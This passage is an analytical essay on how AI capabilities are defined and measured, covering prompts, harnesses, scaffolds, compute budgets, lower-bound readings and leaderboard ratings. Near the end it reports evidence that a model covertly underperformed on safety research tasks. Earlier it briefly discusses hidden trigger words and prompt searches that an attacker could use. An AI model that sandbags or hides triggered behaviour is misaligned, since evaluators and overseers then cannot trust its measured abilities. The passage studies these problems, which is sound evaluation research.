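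Harding and Sharadin insist that a model can try and fail, so they need some reason to prefer the ordinary task to the contrived one. The model's history might provide one. If training rewarded correct sums, we can say that the model's answers are directed at correct sums even when they are wrong. Harding and Sharadin mention that some philosophers explain goals by their history in this way, but they do not commit to this view.

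Behavioural tests can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, such as real understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it. In translation, nearly any change to a sentence changes the right answer, so there may be no harmless changes to test. In such cases, researchers may have to examine and intervene on the model's internal states.

### Where the model ends

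Whether an ability belongs to the model also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its scoring function, so on their account the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the sampling procedure and the prompt are all background conditions.

The model here doesn't include the tokenizer. Developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, but researchers do vary it, and one group improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by splitting the text differently. If the tokenizer were part of the model, those higher scores would belong to a different model. The sampling procedure is also left out, because some evaluations directly read the scores a model gives to possible tokens and sample no text. The computer chips don't count either, because hardly anyone says what GPT-4 can do on one particular set of chips.

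They call the choice largely conventional because they think it depends on which division is most useful for evaluating models. But their rule counts whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, so the boundary depends on what evaluators happen to do. If every evaluator of M began its tests with the same paragraph of instructions, that paragraph would become part of M by this rule, although the weights would not have changed.

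Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, 2026) also think that no choice of which system to evaluate is correct for every purpose. The bare function, the function with its instructions and filters, and the whole product are different systems with different dispositions. They compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. An evaluator should know whether she is measuring the glass alone or the glass and box together. Both are worth measuring, because a hard enough shake can break the glass inside the box.

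People can choose by convention whether "M" includes prompt A, but once they have chosen, how often M gives the right sum is a matter of fact.

### Examples, written steps, filters and further training

The condition about trying lets Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways to raise a score. If we ignore right answers that come by accident, then:

P(correct) = P(tries) × P(correct, given that it tries)

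M may have scored 41 under prompt B by attempting the addition all 100 times and getting 41 right. It may instead have attempted the addition only 44 times, got 41 right, and done something else in the other 56 outputs, such as comment on the question. In that case M succeeded on 93% of its attempts, which is nearly as high as its score under prompt A.

A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. Harding and Sharadin think these work partly by getting the model to try, because the examples help it identify which task to perform. They think a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps, doesn't affect whether the model tries, but makes it more likely to succeed when it does. These effects may overlap, since a worked example can show the method as well as the task. But neither technique changes the weights, so on their account both bring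 out a capability the model already had.

An output filter can mask a model's capability. If a filter catches every harmful answer of a certain kind, the model and filter together can't give a user such an answer, but the model keeps its general capability to produce one. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. We can't break the vase while it is wrapped, but we still have our general ability to break vases.

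Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, does change the weights, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. This can make hate speech much rarer. They think the model mostly becomes less likely to try to produce it, but remains about as likely to succeed when it does try. Their reasons are that this training makes few updates compared with the original training and penalizes large departures from the original model's outputs, and that further fine-tuning or a clever prompt can easily undo or avoid its effect.

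*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) supports a similar view of another kind of training. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions did not significantly alter their measured competence in language, but it did improve their performance. This is evidence about grammar and word meaning in older models, and it may not carry over to longer training that rewards a model for solving hard problems. Whether such training builds new skills or strengthens old ones is the question behind *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*

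### Prompts that contain the answer

A prompt triggers an ability if it gets the model to use something its weights already hold, and supplies the ability if the prompt itself contains what the model needs for the task. If the task is to add numbers that sum to 57, an order to output 57 clearly supplies the answer, while "Please add these numbers carefully" can only trigger an ability the model already has.

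A model that looks up sums in a table is a harder case for Harding and Sharadin. Suppose M answers 23 + 34 by using a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. It will answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, and it will still answer 57 when "plus" replaces "+", so it passes the test of trying to add. The test can show that M isn't adding only if the evaluator also alters the table, for example by listing 23 + 34 as 58. This doesn't change the question, so a model that is adding should still answer 57. But if the table is always correct in ordinary use, M will never meet a wrong entry, and Harding and Sharadin would leave that change out of the test.

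Harding and Sharadin might reply that M can add in that setting. They allow that Kevin can detect forgeries if he has memorized every Ming vase, and that if he has memorized fewer, he has a narrower ability in settings where he meets only those vases. So a model with all 8,100 sums in its weights could count as able to add two-digit numbers. A model with the sums in its prompt behaves the same way, but those sums are outside the boundary that Harding and Sharadin drew. The natural conclusion is that the model and prompt together can add, and that M contributes the ability to read a table.

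*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, has a more direct way to separate the two contributions. Many tasks have prerequisites, smaller tasks that a model must get right on the way. The study measures how often a model succeeds at the main task when it is given no help with the prerequisites, correct answers to them, or false answers. Cap(X; a) is the probability of success at X when the experimenter sets the prerequisites to state a.

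The same method would work on M. An evaluator could test M without the table, with the correct table, and with a table in which half the entries are wrong. If M scores 94 with the correct table and 47 with the false one, and its new mistakes match the false entries, it is copying from the table. If it scores 94 all three times, the table made no difference. The evaluator can check a few-shot prompt the same way by putting wrong sums in the examples. If M still adds correctly, it probably used the examples only to identify the kind of task.

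When the table contains false entries, M's answers show what it follows, which may differ from what it could do alone. A person who adds well may copy a wrong sum from a table if told to use it. M's score without the table is therefore better evidence of whether it can add by itself, though a low score could have another cause, such as a badly worded question.

### Prompts that teach a method

Let x # y mean x + 2y. This operation is unlikely to appear under this name in any model's training data, but a prompt can state the rule in one line and ask for 23 # 34. If M answers 91, and answers 92 when asked for 24 # 34 instead, it passes the test of trying. So by Harding and Sharadin's definition, M can compute #, and could do so before anyone wrote the prompt.

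That is a strange thing to say, although an accountant who had never seen the symbol would be in much the same position. M gets the rule from the prompt, but it can already double, add and follow a written rule. A one-line rule can't contain 8,100 answers, so M must do most of the computation for each question, unlike in the case of the table.

But a short prompt does not show that the model already had the ability. A general-purpose computer can do almost any calculation with a suitable program, and some of those programs are very short. If every prompt that teaches a method only reveals an existing ability, then a model that follows instructions well enough already has every ability that a prompt could teach it. Saying "M can compute # once it has the rule" avoids that conclusion and makes it clearer what a user has to provide.

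A prompt that explains how to add in columns is harder to classify, because M may have already learned the method in training. If M does just as well without the explanation, when the prompt only asks it to work step by step, then it had already learned the method. If M succeeds only with the explanation, the prompt may have taught M the method or reminded M of it, and we can't tell which from the score. Briefly training M on sums wouldn't settle the question either, since that could also teach the method.

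### Prompts found only by a long search

Suppose M adds badly under every ordinary prompt, but a computer tries a million prompts and finds one under which M scores 94. Harding and Sharadin require only that some suitable conditions exist, so the length of the search doesn't matter to them. A reader may suspect that the search created the ability.

We can estimate how much the search could have contributed. Choosing one prompt out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The answers to 100 random two-digit sums contain about 700 bits. If the million prompts were ordinary requests with no sums or methods in them, choosing the best one could have added only about three answers' worth of information, so nearly all the rest must have come from M.

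A search that builds a prompt token by token, however, could encode the test's answers in the prompt, even if the prompt looks like nonsense to a person. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a string of 100 freely chosen tokens can carry up to about 1,560 bits, more than enough for all the answers. Testing the same prompt on new sums would reveal such encoding. If M's score stays near 94, the prompt did not merely encode answers to the original test, although M could still have learned a method from it.

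So a long search is no reason by itself to deny that M has the ability, though it does show that the ability is very local in Kittle's sense. Whether this matters depends on who uses M. An office worker who types ordinary requests will hardly ever see M add well, but an attacker can run the search herself or copy the prompt from someone who has.

### A model that never tries

Lehrer's candy example has a close parallel in machine learning. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works so well that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They would want to say that the training has removed the capability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then their account implies that the capability remains. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value here, because their notion of trying is so thin.

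They suggest adopting Mandelkern and colleagues' repair, so that a model can do X only if some practically available action would lead to X if the model tried it. They would measure an action's availability by the probability of the strings of text that carry it out. This measure is more definite than anything Mandelkern and colleagues say about people, and it doesn't use ability to explain ability. If every relevant string has practically no chance of appearing, the model can't do X, as intended.

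It does not specify how small the chance must be. For one user, a model that tries once in a million conversations has almost lost the capability, but a company that serves a billion conversations can expect about a thousand attempts. The chance also depends on the prompt. A model that tries only when it sees a certain secret word would look incapable in any test that left the word out, but anyone who knew the word could easily prompt the action.

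The repair leaves a further problem for people who care about a model's weights. Two models might never produce hate speech under any prompt, one because it has lost what it would need to write it, and the other because a late step in the calculation blocks it. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test gives the same result for both, but a little fine-tuning might restore the behaviour only in the second. Harding and Sharadin accept that success after a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original model, and suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard a capability is to bring out. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that measure may be more useful than knowing whether the original model "can" do it.

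### The best prompt, the average prompt or the whole pattern

Some later work adopts the account without much argument. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* repeats the short version, that a system that would reliably succeed if it "tried" has the capability. Other researchers use competing definitions of capability.

Harding and Sharadin would compare two models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is trying. M scores 94 at its best and the second invented model, N, scores 70, so by this standard M is better at adding. In the theories that Jo and Wilson work out for AI, an evaluator can measure a model's capability only by averaging over the natural ways to word a question. If prompts A and B were the only natural wordings and equally common, M would average 67.5 and N would still score 70, so N would be better. Jo and Wilson do not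 claim that any one theory is correct, but they show that the choice of theory can change which conclusion the same results support.

Voudouris and colleagues treat a capability as a pattern rather than as success in the best conditions, though they cite Harding and Sharadin on the need to specify the subject of a measurement. They write the pattern as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the context and the properties θ of the system. To measure arithmetic, they would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and record how the chance of a correct answer changes. They also object to searching for prompts that provoke harmful behaviour, because a few successes can't show whether the behaviour would appear only under contrived provocation or across many contexts.

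That objection is fair if the question is how M usually behaves, which is what they had in mind. It is weaker if the question is whether M can do something, since one prompt that triggers the ability is enough to show that it can. The full pattern, including M's success under prompt A, its failures under prompt B, and any trouble with carrying under both, would serve both purposes. But nobody can test every prompt, and a pattern drawn from a sample of ordinary ones could easily miss the single prompt that an attacker needs.

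## How capability evaluations handle prompts, tools and computing budget

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement. The model had the same weights both times, so it is unclear which score represents its actual capability.

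### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account of the two setups, but it covers the previous version of the model, GPT-6 Astra. That version had a similar gap, with best scores of 99.9% and 62.7%.

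The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send back whatever the model needs to remember about the game. The Standard harness sends back the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tried both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

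| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting changes Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. How much reasoning helps Astra at these games therefore depends on the harness.

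*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported the gap, but its title seems wrong to give the harness all the credit. The adapter contains nothing about the games and only gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it no longer had to work things out again. A chess player who forgot her analysis after every move would also play worse, but we would still credit her for the games she plays with her memory intact.

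Other harnesses do account for much of a model's score. With a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to the news site The Decoder. The strategy for the known game presumably came largely from the people who built the harness. ARC Prize at first kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into a system for one task.

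A third harness, PRO-LONG, is harder to classify. It lets a model write and run programs, and Astra used it to write a maze solver, a program that predicted the movements of patrols, and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the tools during the test, so the skill in them came from its weights, and the harness provided a computer to run them on.

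ARC Prize now reports both the Standard and the Provider Adapter scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so the comparison is fair. Models also still have room to improve on it. The Standard score rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapter score was already 99.9% and could only rise to 100%.

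### Scaffolds do not help every model equally

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same questions, running each model with three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants. The tasks may involve searching the web, reading files and combining several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

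The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and using a tool. Planner-then-executor has it write a whole plan without tools, then carry out the plan from a fresh prompt. Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work into three roles, so that the model plans, acts and checks its own progress. The following gaps, in percentage points, are between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out attempts that failed because of a software error:

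| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before the study, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds. The company that made the model seems to matter more than the model's strength. At Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct for all three Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. More structure can also lower accuracy. With planner-then-executor, Haiku got only 22.6% of the easier questions right, its worst result at that level.

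The choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. At Level 2, Gemini led Opus by 69% to 56% with ReAct but trailed it by 75% to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. An evaluator who tried only one scaffold might therefore have ranked the models wrongly.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The software error affected only the Claude models, and if the failed attempts count as wrong answers, the Opus gap shrinks from 28 points to 14 and Gemini stays ahead with both scaffolds. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a full web browser instead of a search tool, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, though most people would turn it on for hard tasks. Random variation alone would usually produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, so a gap as small as GPT-5.5's may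 be mostly noise.

Still, the largest gaps are in line with earlier work. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort. He also cites a study by Ndzomga that compared 33 scaffolds and found that the models' scores shifted but their ranking stayed stable. Reversals like the one between Opus and Gemini may therefore be uncommon.

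### What a larger budget buys

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop a model. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a problem gets the same zero as one that had no idea how to start. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how often this matters. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly:

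| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
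| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already allow so many tokens there that McFadyen and colleagues could not even double the budget. The result on HealthBench is more surprising, because a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The two large gains are uncertain because each has a margin of error of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

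Newer models usually reached higher scores at large computing budgets, mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. A small fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, which would make progress look slower than it is.

To decide whether a model had stopped improving, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score y at the largest budget with its score at half that budget:

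g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, g is roughly the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. A curve counted as flat if g was below 1. A model that rises from 50% to 50.2% when its budget doubles has a g of about 0.66, so it counts as flat. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

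A model's score can stop rising with more tokens before the model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But letting the models submit more than one answer raised the share of good answers by 14 points, and spreading the tokens over ten short runs instead of one long one raised it from 50% to 78%. These figures give credit if any of the answers is good, so some of the gain comes from having more chances. Under stricter scoring that counted only the first or last answer, the success rate fell most on HealthBench, where models tended to find a good answer and then move away from it.

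### When the context hardly matters

Some evaluations find that prompt style has very little effect. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) drew exam questions from a private bank of 220,000, mostly at university level and all in Chinese. They posed the questions in three ways: plainly, with a few solved examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. For the three models they compared, scores under the best and worst styles differed by 1.6, 2.8 and 3.0 points, and the models ranked in the same order under every style.

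Those gaps are much smaller than the 45 points between the best and worst prompt formats for Llama-2-70B-chat. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues compared three sensible ways of asking, while the larger figure comes from a search for extremes. Their models also scored around 90%, which left little room for a better prompt to help. The type of question matters too, because rewording a question can't teach a model facts it never learned, such as which treatment a disease requires. Zhang and colleagues attributed 47.7% of the models' mistakes to gaps in subject knowledge.

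If missing knowledge is the problem, web access should help more than rewording the prompt. Zhang and colleagues say it does, but their evidence is weak. Web search raised the score of one older model, GPT-4o, by 1.2 points, less than any of the three gaps between prompting styles.

Context seems to matter most when a task takes many steps, because a model can lose track of its work, use the wrong tool or run out of budget. It matters less when the answer depends on one fact that the model either knows or doesn't. But a single setting can also have a large effect on problems that need only a short final answer. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes how a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, performed on 500 such problems from competition mathematics. With its "thinking" mode on, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems, and scored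 7.9%. With the mode off, which is the default, it scored between 44% and 52%, about six times as high.

### What published papers say about their settings

Readers can allow for effects like these only if the evaluator describes the setup. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers and could read the full text of about a quarter. Where a setting applied to the model, 71.9% of these papers described the prompting strategy, but only 21.2% reported whether the reasoning mode was on, and 5.6% reported whether the model had tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

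Small losses can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine nine settings, each of which slightly lowers a model's score. If each setting preserves 95% of the score and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its score. If each preserves 90%, it keeps 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of one set of software problems, and they estimate that nine downgrades would reduce this to 9.9%. The estimate is rough because six of the nine steps are themselves estimates and the other three also swap in an older model. The effects of real settings also depend on each other. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score barely fell when ARC Prize turned its reasoning off.

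### Three readings of a score

The most cautious reading of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is that it is a fact about Astra and the Standard harness together. It is then compatible with the 99.9%, just as a car can use different amounts of fuel in town and on the motorway. Starace goes further and concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". "Not model properties" seems too strong. Any exact copy of Astra would also score about 62.7% with that harness, so by the duplicate test the score is a fact about the model, as long as we mention the harness.

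People who worry about what a model could do often read its score as a lower bound instead. Let s(M, c) be the score that the model M would get on average in context c, and let K be the set of contexts that don't supply the answers. M's capability is then its best score in any of these contexts:

C(M) = the maximum of s(M, c) over all c in K

C(M) is the maximum score across the contexts in K, so the score in any one of those contexts is a lower bound on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% and 100% are both true lower bounds, but the 100% is more informative. If "the model's score" means the best it can do, the answer is 100%, but 70.3% is the better number for comparing Astra with another company's model on equal terms.

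A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model's own ability produced it. The 97.1% for Opus 4.6 is not a lower bound if the hand-built harness contained the strategy, because that harness is outside K. Memorized answers also prevent a score from being a lower bound. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, and he accepts that memorization may have raised some scores on the easier level.

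Lower bounds also don't show which of two models is better. If one model can solve at least 60% of a test and another at least 50%, the second may still be stronger, because its evaluator may not have tried as hard.

A user can reasonably treat a model's score as an upper bound on what they will get if the evaluator had more time, money or skill than they will have, but not if their own setup is better than the evaluator's. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models after every submission whether it was correct, and let them submit up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by only 9 without it. Few users could provide such feedback, because they rarely have someone at hand who already knows the answer. Other users can do better than the evaluator. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on such games,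 for example, but OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations were enough to raise its score to 99.9%.

### Which reading evaluators adopt

METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. According to Starace, its paper on measuring tasks by the time they take people describes the published results as reasonable lower bounds and warns that better elicitation can make a very large difference. This warning fits a 2024 METR finding, recounted by Gringras and Salahshoor, that on certain tasks better elicitation changed the results much more than moving to a new version of the model did. However, METR's staff spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. The bounds for those two are probably closer to what the models can do, which makes comparisons with the others less reliable.

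McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also call their results a conservative lower bound, because they used one simple scaffold and didn't look for the best one for each benchmark. They recommend reporting a curve of scores against budget rather than a single number, and stating the rules for tools, feedback and submissions alongside it. The curve describes the model and its setup together, and shows what a wealthy attacker might achieve at the high end and what someone with little money could achieve at the low end.

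International guidance supports two readings of a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a capability in terms of "specific conditions", which fits reading a score as a result for a model and its setup together. The International Network's warning about badly suited prompts fits reading a low score more like a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator can easily combine these readings by recording exactly what the model did under stated conditions and then saying that it can do at least this much.

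Neither reading supports the claim on which safety assessments often rest, that a model can't do something.

### From "not shown" to "not possessed"

Suppose that an evaluator searches thoroughly for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it. How confident should she be that the model lacks it? That depends on how likely the search was to miss it. Let p be the probability she gave to the model's having the ability before the search, and m the probability that the search would miss an ability that is there. If the search never reports an ability that isn't there, then afterwards:

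P(has it, given that nothing turned up) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If she first put the chance that the model has the ability at 50%, and her search misses one ability in ten, she should now put it at about 9%. If the search misses half of them, she should put it at 33%. If she began at 90%, perhaps because very similar models have the ability, even the search that misses only one in ten leaves her at 47%. A failed search is therefore evidence that the ability is absent, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is without some idea of the miss rate, m.

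More testing doesn't always make the chance of missing an ability (m) small, because tests often fail for a shared reason. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 10% chance of revealing the ability, all of them would miss it only 12% of the time. But the small Qwen model attempted 500 problems, and 5,000 more would have produced the same misleading result, because its thinking mode made it repeat itself on almost all of them. Changing one setting revealed more about the model's ability than extra questions would have.

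In that case, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the small model's weights, and the model's score with thinking on rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit mainly stopped the model from repeating itself, although people were misled into thinking it had created mathematical ability. Most of that ability must have been there already, because the unedited model did about as well with thinking off. Novaknown reports that similar edits to a different small model, which rarely repeated itself, raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

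A model may also fail because it isn't trying. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that Astra did worse than it could on some tasks without revealing this. Such a model might fail under every prompt and scaffold, and a larger computing budget would not help. This is why Harding and Sharadin consider only outputs that are best explained by an attempt at the task. An evaluator who can't tell whether the model is trying has very little basis for estimating m.

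An evaluator can strengthen the inference by varying the scaffold, the reasoning setting and the number of separate attempts as well as the wording, and by checking that her method reveals the ability in a model known to have it. The UK AI Security Institute did something close to this second check. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, well before using up its budget of 100 million tokens. A later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, completed most of the steps under the same rules. The setup therefore did not prevent a capable model from succeeding, and McFadyen and colleagues think it likely that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its capability. I think that is the best explanation, though Starace's results show that a scaffold can suit one model much better than another, even when both come from the same company.

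### What a better scaffold does to an earlier claim

An evaluator might test a model, M, with the best scaffold available in January, find that M fails at a task, and report that M can't do it. In June, somebody writes a better scaffold and M succeeds. If M's weights are the same and the scaffold didn't do the task for it, then M could already do the task in January. The report was false, although it may have been a reasonable conclusion from the evidence the evaluator had.

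Other reports would have remained true. "M fails with this scaffold and this budget" is as true in June as it was in January, and "M can solve at least 20% of these problems" is still true if M turns out to solve 60%. But "no known scaffold gets M to do this for less than $10,000" may have been true in January and false by June, even if nobody changed the model, because it depends partly on what people have invented and what computing costs.

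The earlier report that M lacked the capability may still be right if the new harness supplies the answer, for example if an engineer wrote a winning strategy for a game into it. A fair check is to test M with the same harness on a game the engineer has never seen. If M fails there and also fails with simpler harnesses, its first success probably came from the engineer's strategy.

If a company keeps a model's weights private, a claim that the model lacks some ability may only need to hold for a limited time. The company can test the model again when scaffolds improve, and add safeguards or withdraw it if the result changes. A company can't take back weights it has published, so a claim that a published model is safe because it lacks some ability has to hold for scaffolds that nobody has written yet and for computing budgets that may be ordinary in a few years.

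## Capabilities defined by comparison with other models or with people

A leaderboard rating compares a model with other models, and a claim that a model outperforms experts compares it with people. Either result can change even if the model, prompt, tools and computing budget stay the same, because somebody releases a new model or the evaluator recruits different experts.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

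Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised a way to rate chess players from the results of their games. Many leaderboards now rate AI models on the same scale. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1400. The power of ten is then 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 200 to both leaves A's chance the same, and a rating of 1500 alone doesn't indicate whether a player is good.

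In chess, ratings change after every game, and an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. The winner gains K × (1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of that win and K is a constant such as 32, and the loser loses the same amount. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and win one game each. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a slight upset worth 17.5 points, so B finishes at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. Favouring the more recent winner makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but a model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games.

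The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by using all the results at once. It gives each competitor a strength, β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

This is the same curve in different units, and one unit of β equals about 174 Elo points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, prefer it because the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. On their website, researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote between answers from two randomly chosen models. By January 2026 the site had 47 models and over 20,000 votes. The ratings are the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each model.

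These ratings also depend on who votes and what they ask. Zhao and colleagues make the models answer in plain text, because bold type and bullet points can sway voters. Even so, a model could gain or lose points if schoolchildren voted instead of researchers.

### What changes when a rival leaves

Suppose model M wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival X and 80% with a rival Y, so its mean win rate is 85%. If a stronger model Z, which M beats only 30% of the time, replaces X, M's mean win rate drops to 55%. M's weights and answers stay the same, so this is a mere Cambridge change, a change only in how M relates to other models.

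A Bradley-Terry rating for M can stay the same when Z replaces X. In Elo points, M is 382 above X, 241 above Y and 147 below Z. If M's rating is 1500, X's is 1118, Y's is 1259 and Z's is 1647, and replacing X with Z doesn't change the gap between M and Y.

But because only differences between ratings matter, the people who run a leaderboard have to choose a zero point. If they set the average rating of the pool to 1500, M's rating is about 1708 in the pool with X and about 1531 in the pool with Z. Someone who saw only M's ratings might think M had got worse, although its chance of beating Y is still 80%.

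If the questions and judges are fixed, model M's chance of beating opponent Y depends only on M and Y, so any exact copy of M would have the same chance. M's mean win rate and the zero point of the rating scale also depend on the rest of the pool.

### How an unrelated model can reverse an order

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per competitor is enough to predict every result. This assumption fails if the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. In a pool of just A and B, A leads by 147 Elo points. If C joins and every pair receives the same number of votes, all three have equal ratings.

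The order can even reverse. With 100 votes between A and B and 1,000 votes for each of the other pairs, B finishes about 218 points above A, although A wins 70% of their direct comparisons. Most of the evidence about A and B then comes from their results against C, which usually beats A and usually loses to B.

Circular results may be one reason for the shifts that Fleisig and colleagues found on real leaderboards. Zhao and colleagues keep adding models to their site, so anyone who quotes a rating from it should give the date.

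### Freezing the opponents

An evaluator can stop the pool from changing by keeping the same opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University in which people write programs that play against each other. The opponents are 1,920 of the old programs, with fixed Elo ratings. An AI model writes a new program for each game, revises it after trial matches, and receives the rating of its best version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's Claude Code harness, reached first place in six games, and none of the seven models tested came first in the other six.

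A model tested next year can face the same opponents, so its results will be comparable with these. An exact copy of Opus 5.5 in the same harness should also get about the same ratings, whatever other models exist by then. The ratings are still relative to the old programs, but they no longer depend on which AI models are currently popular.

Even with frozen opponents, a rating means little outside its own game. A rating of 534 was enough for first place in the game Rollman, while Opus 5.5 ranked fifteenth in LOTA with 2,224, so Yang and colleagues don't average ratings across games. A frozen pool can also become too easy. Each run in the study stops when a program reaches first place, so the results don't show how much further a model could have improved.

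### Item response theory

A model can also be measured against tasks instead of rivals. Item response theory, a group of statistical methods developed for exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. Its basic formula is the one given earlier for capabilities, where a sets the steepness of the curve. When a is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task's difficulty in place of a rival's strength. A statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who solved what. A task that few models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

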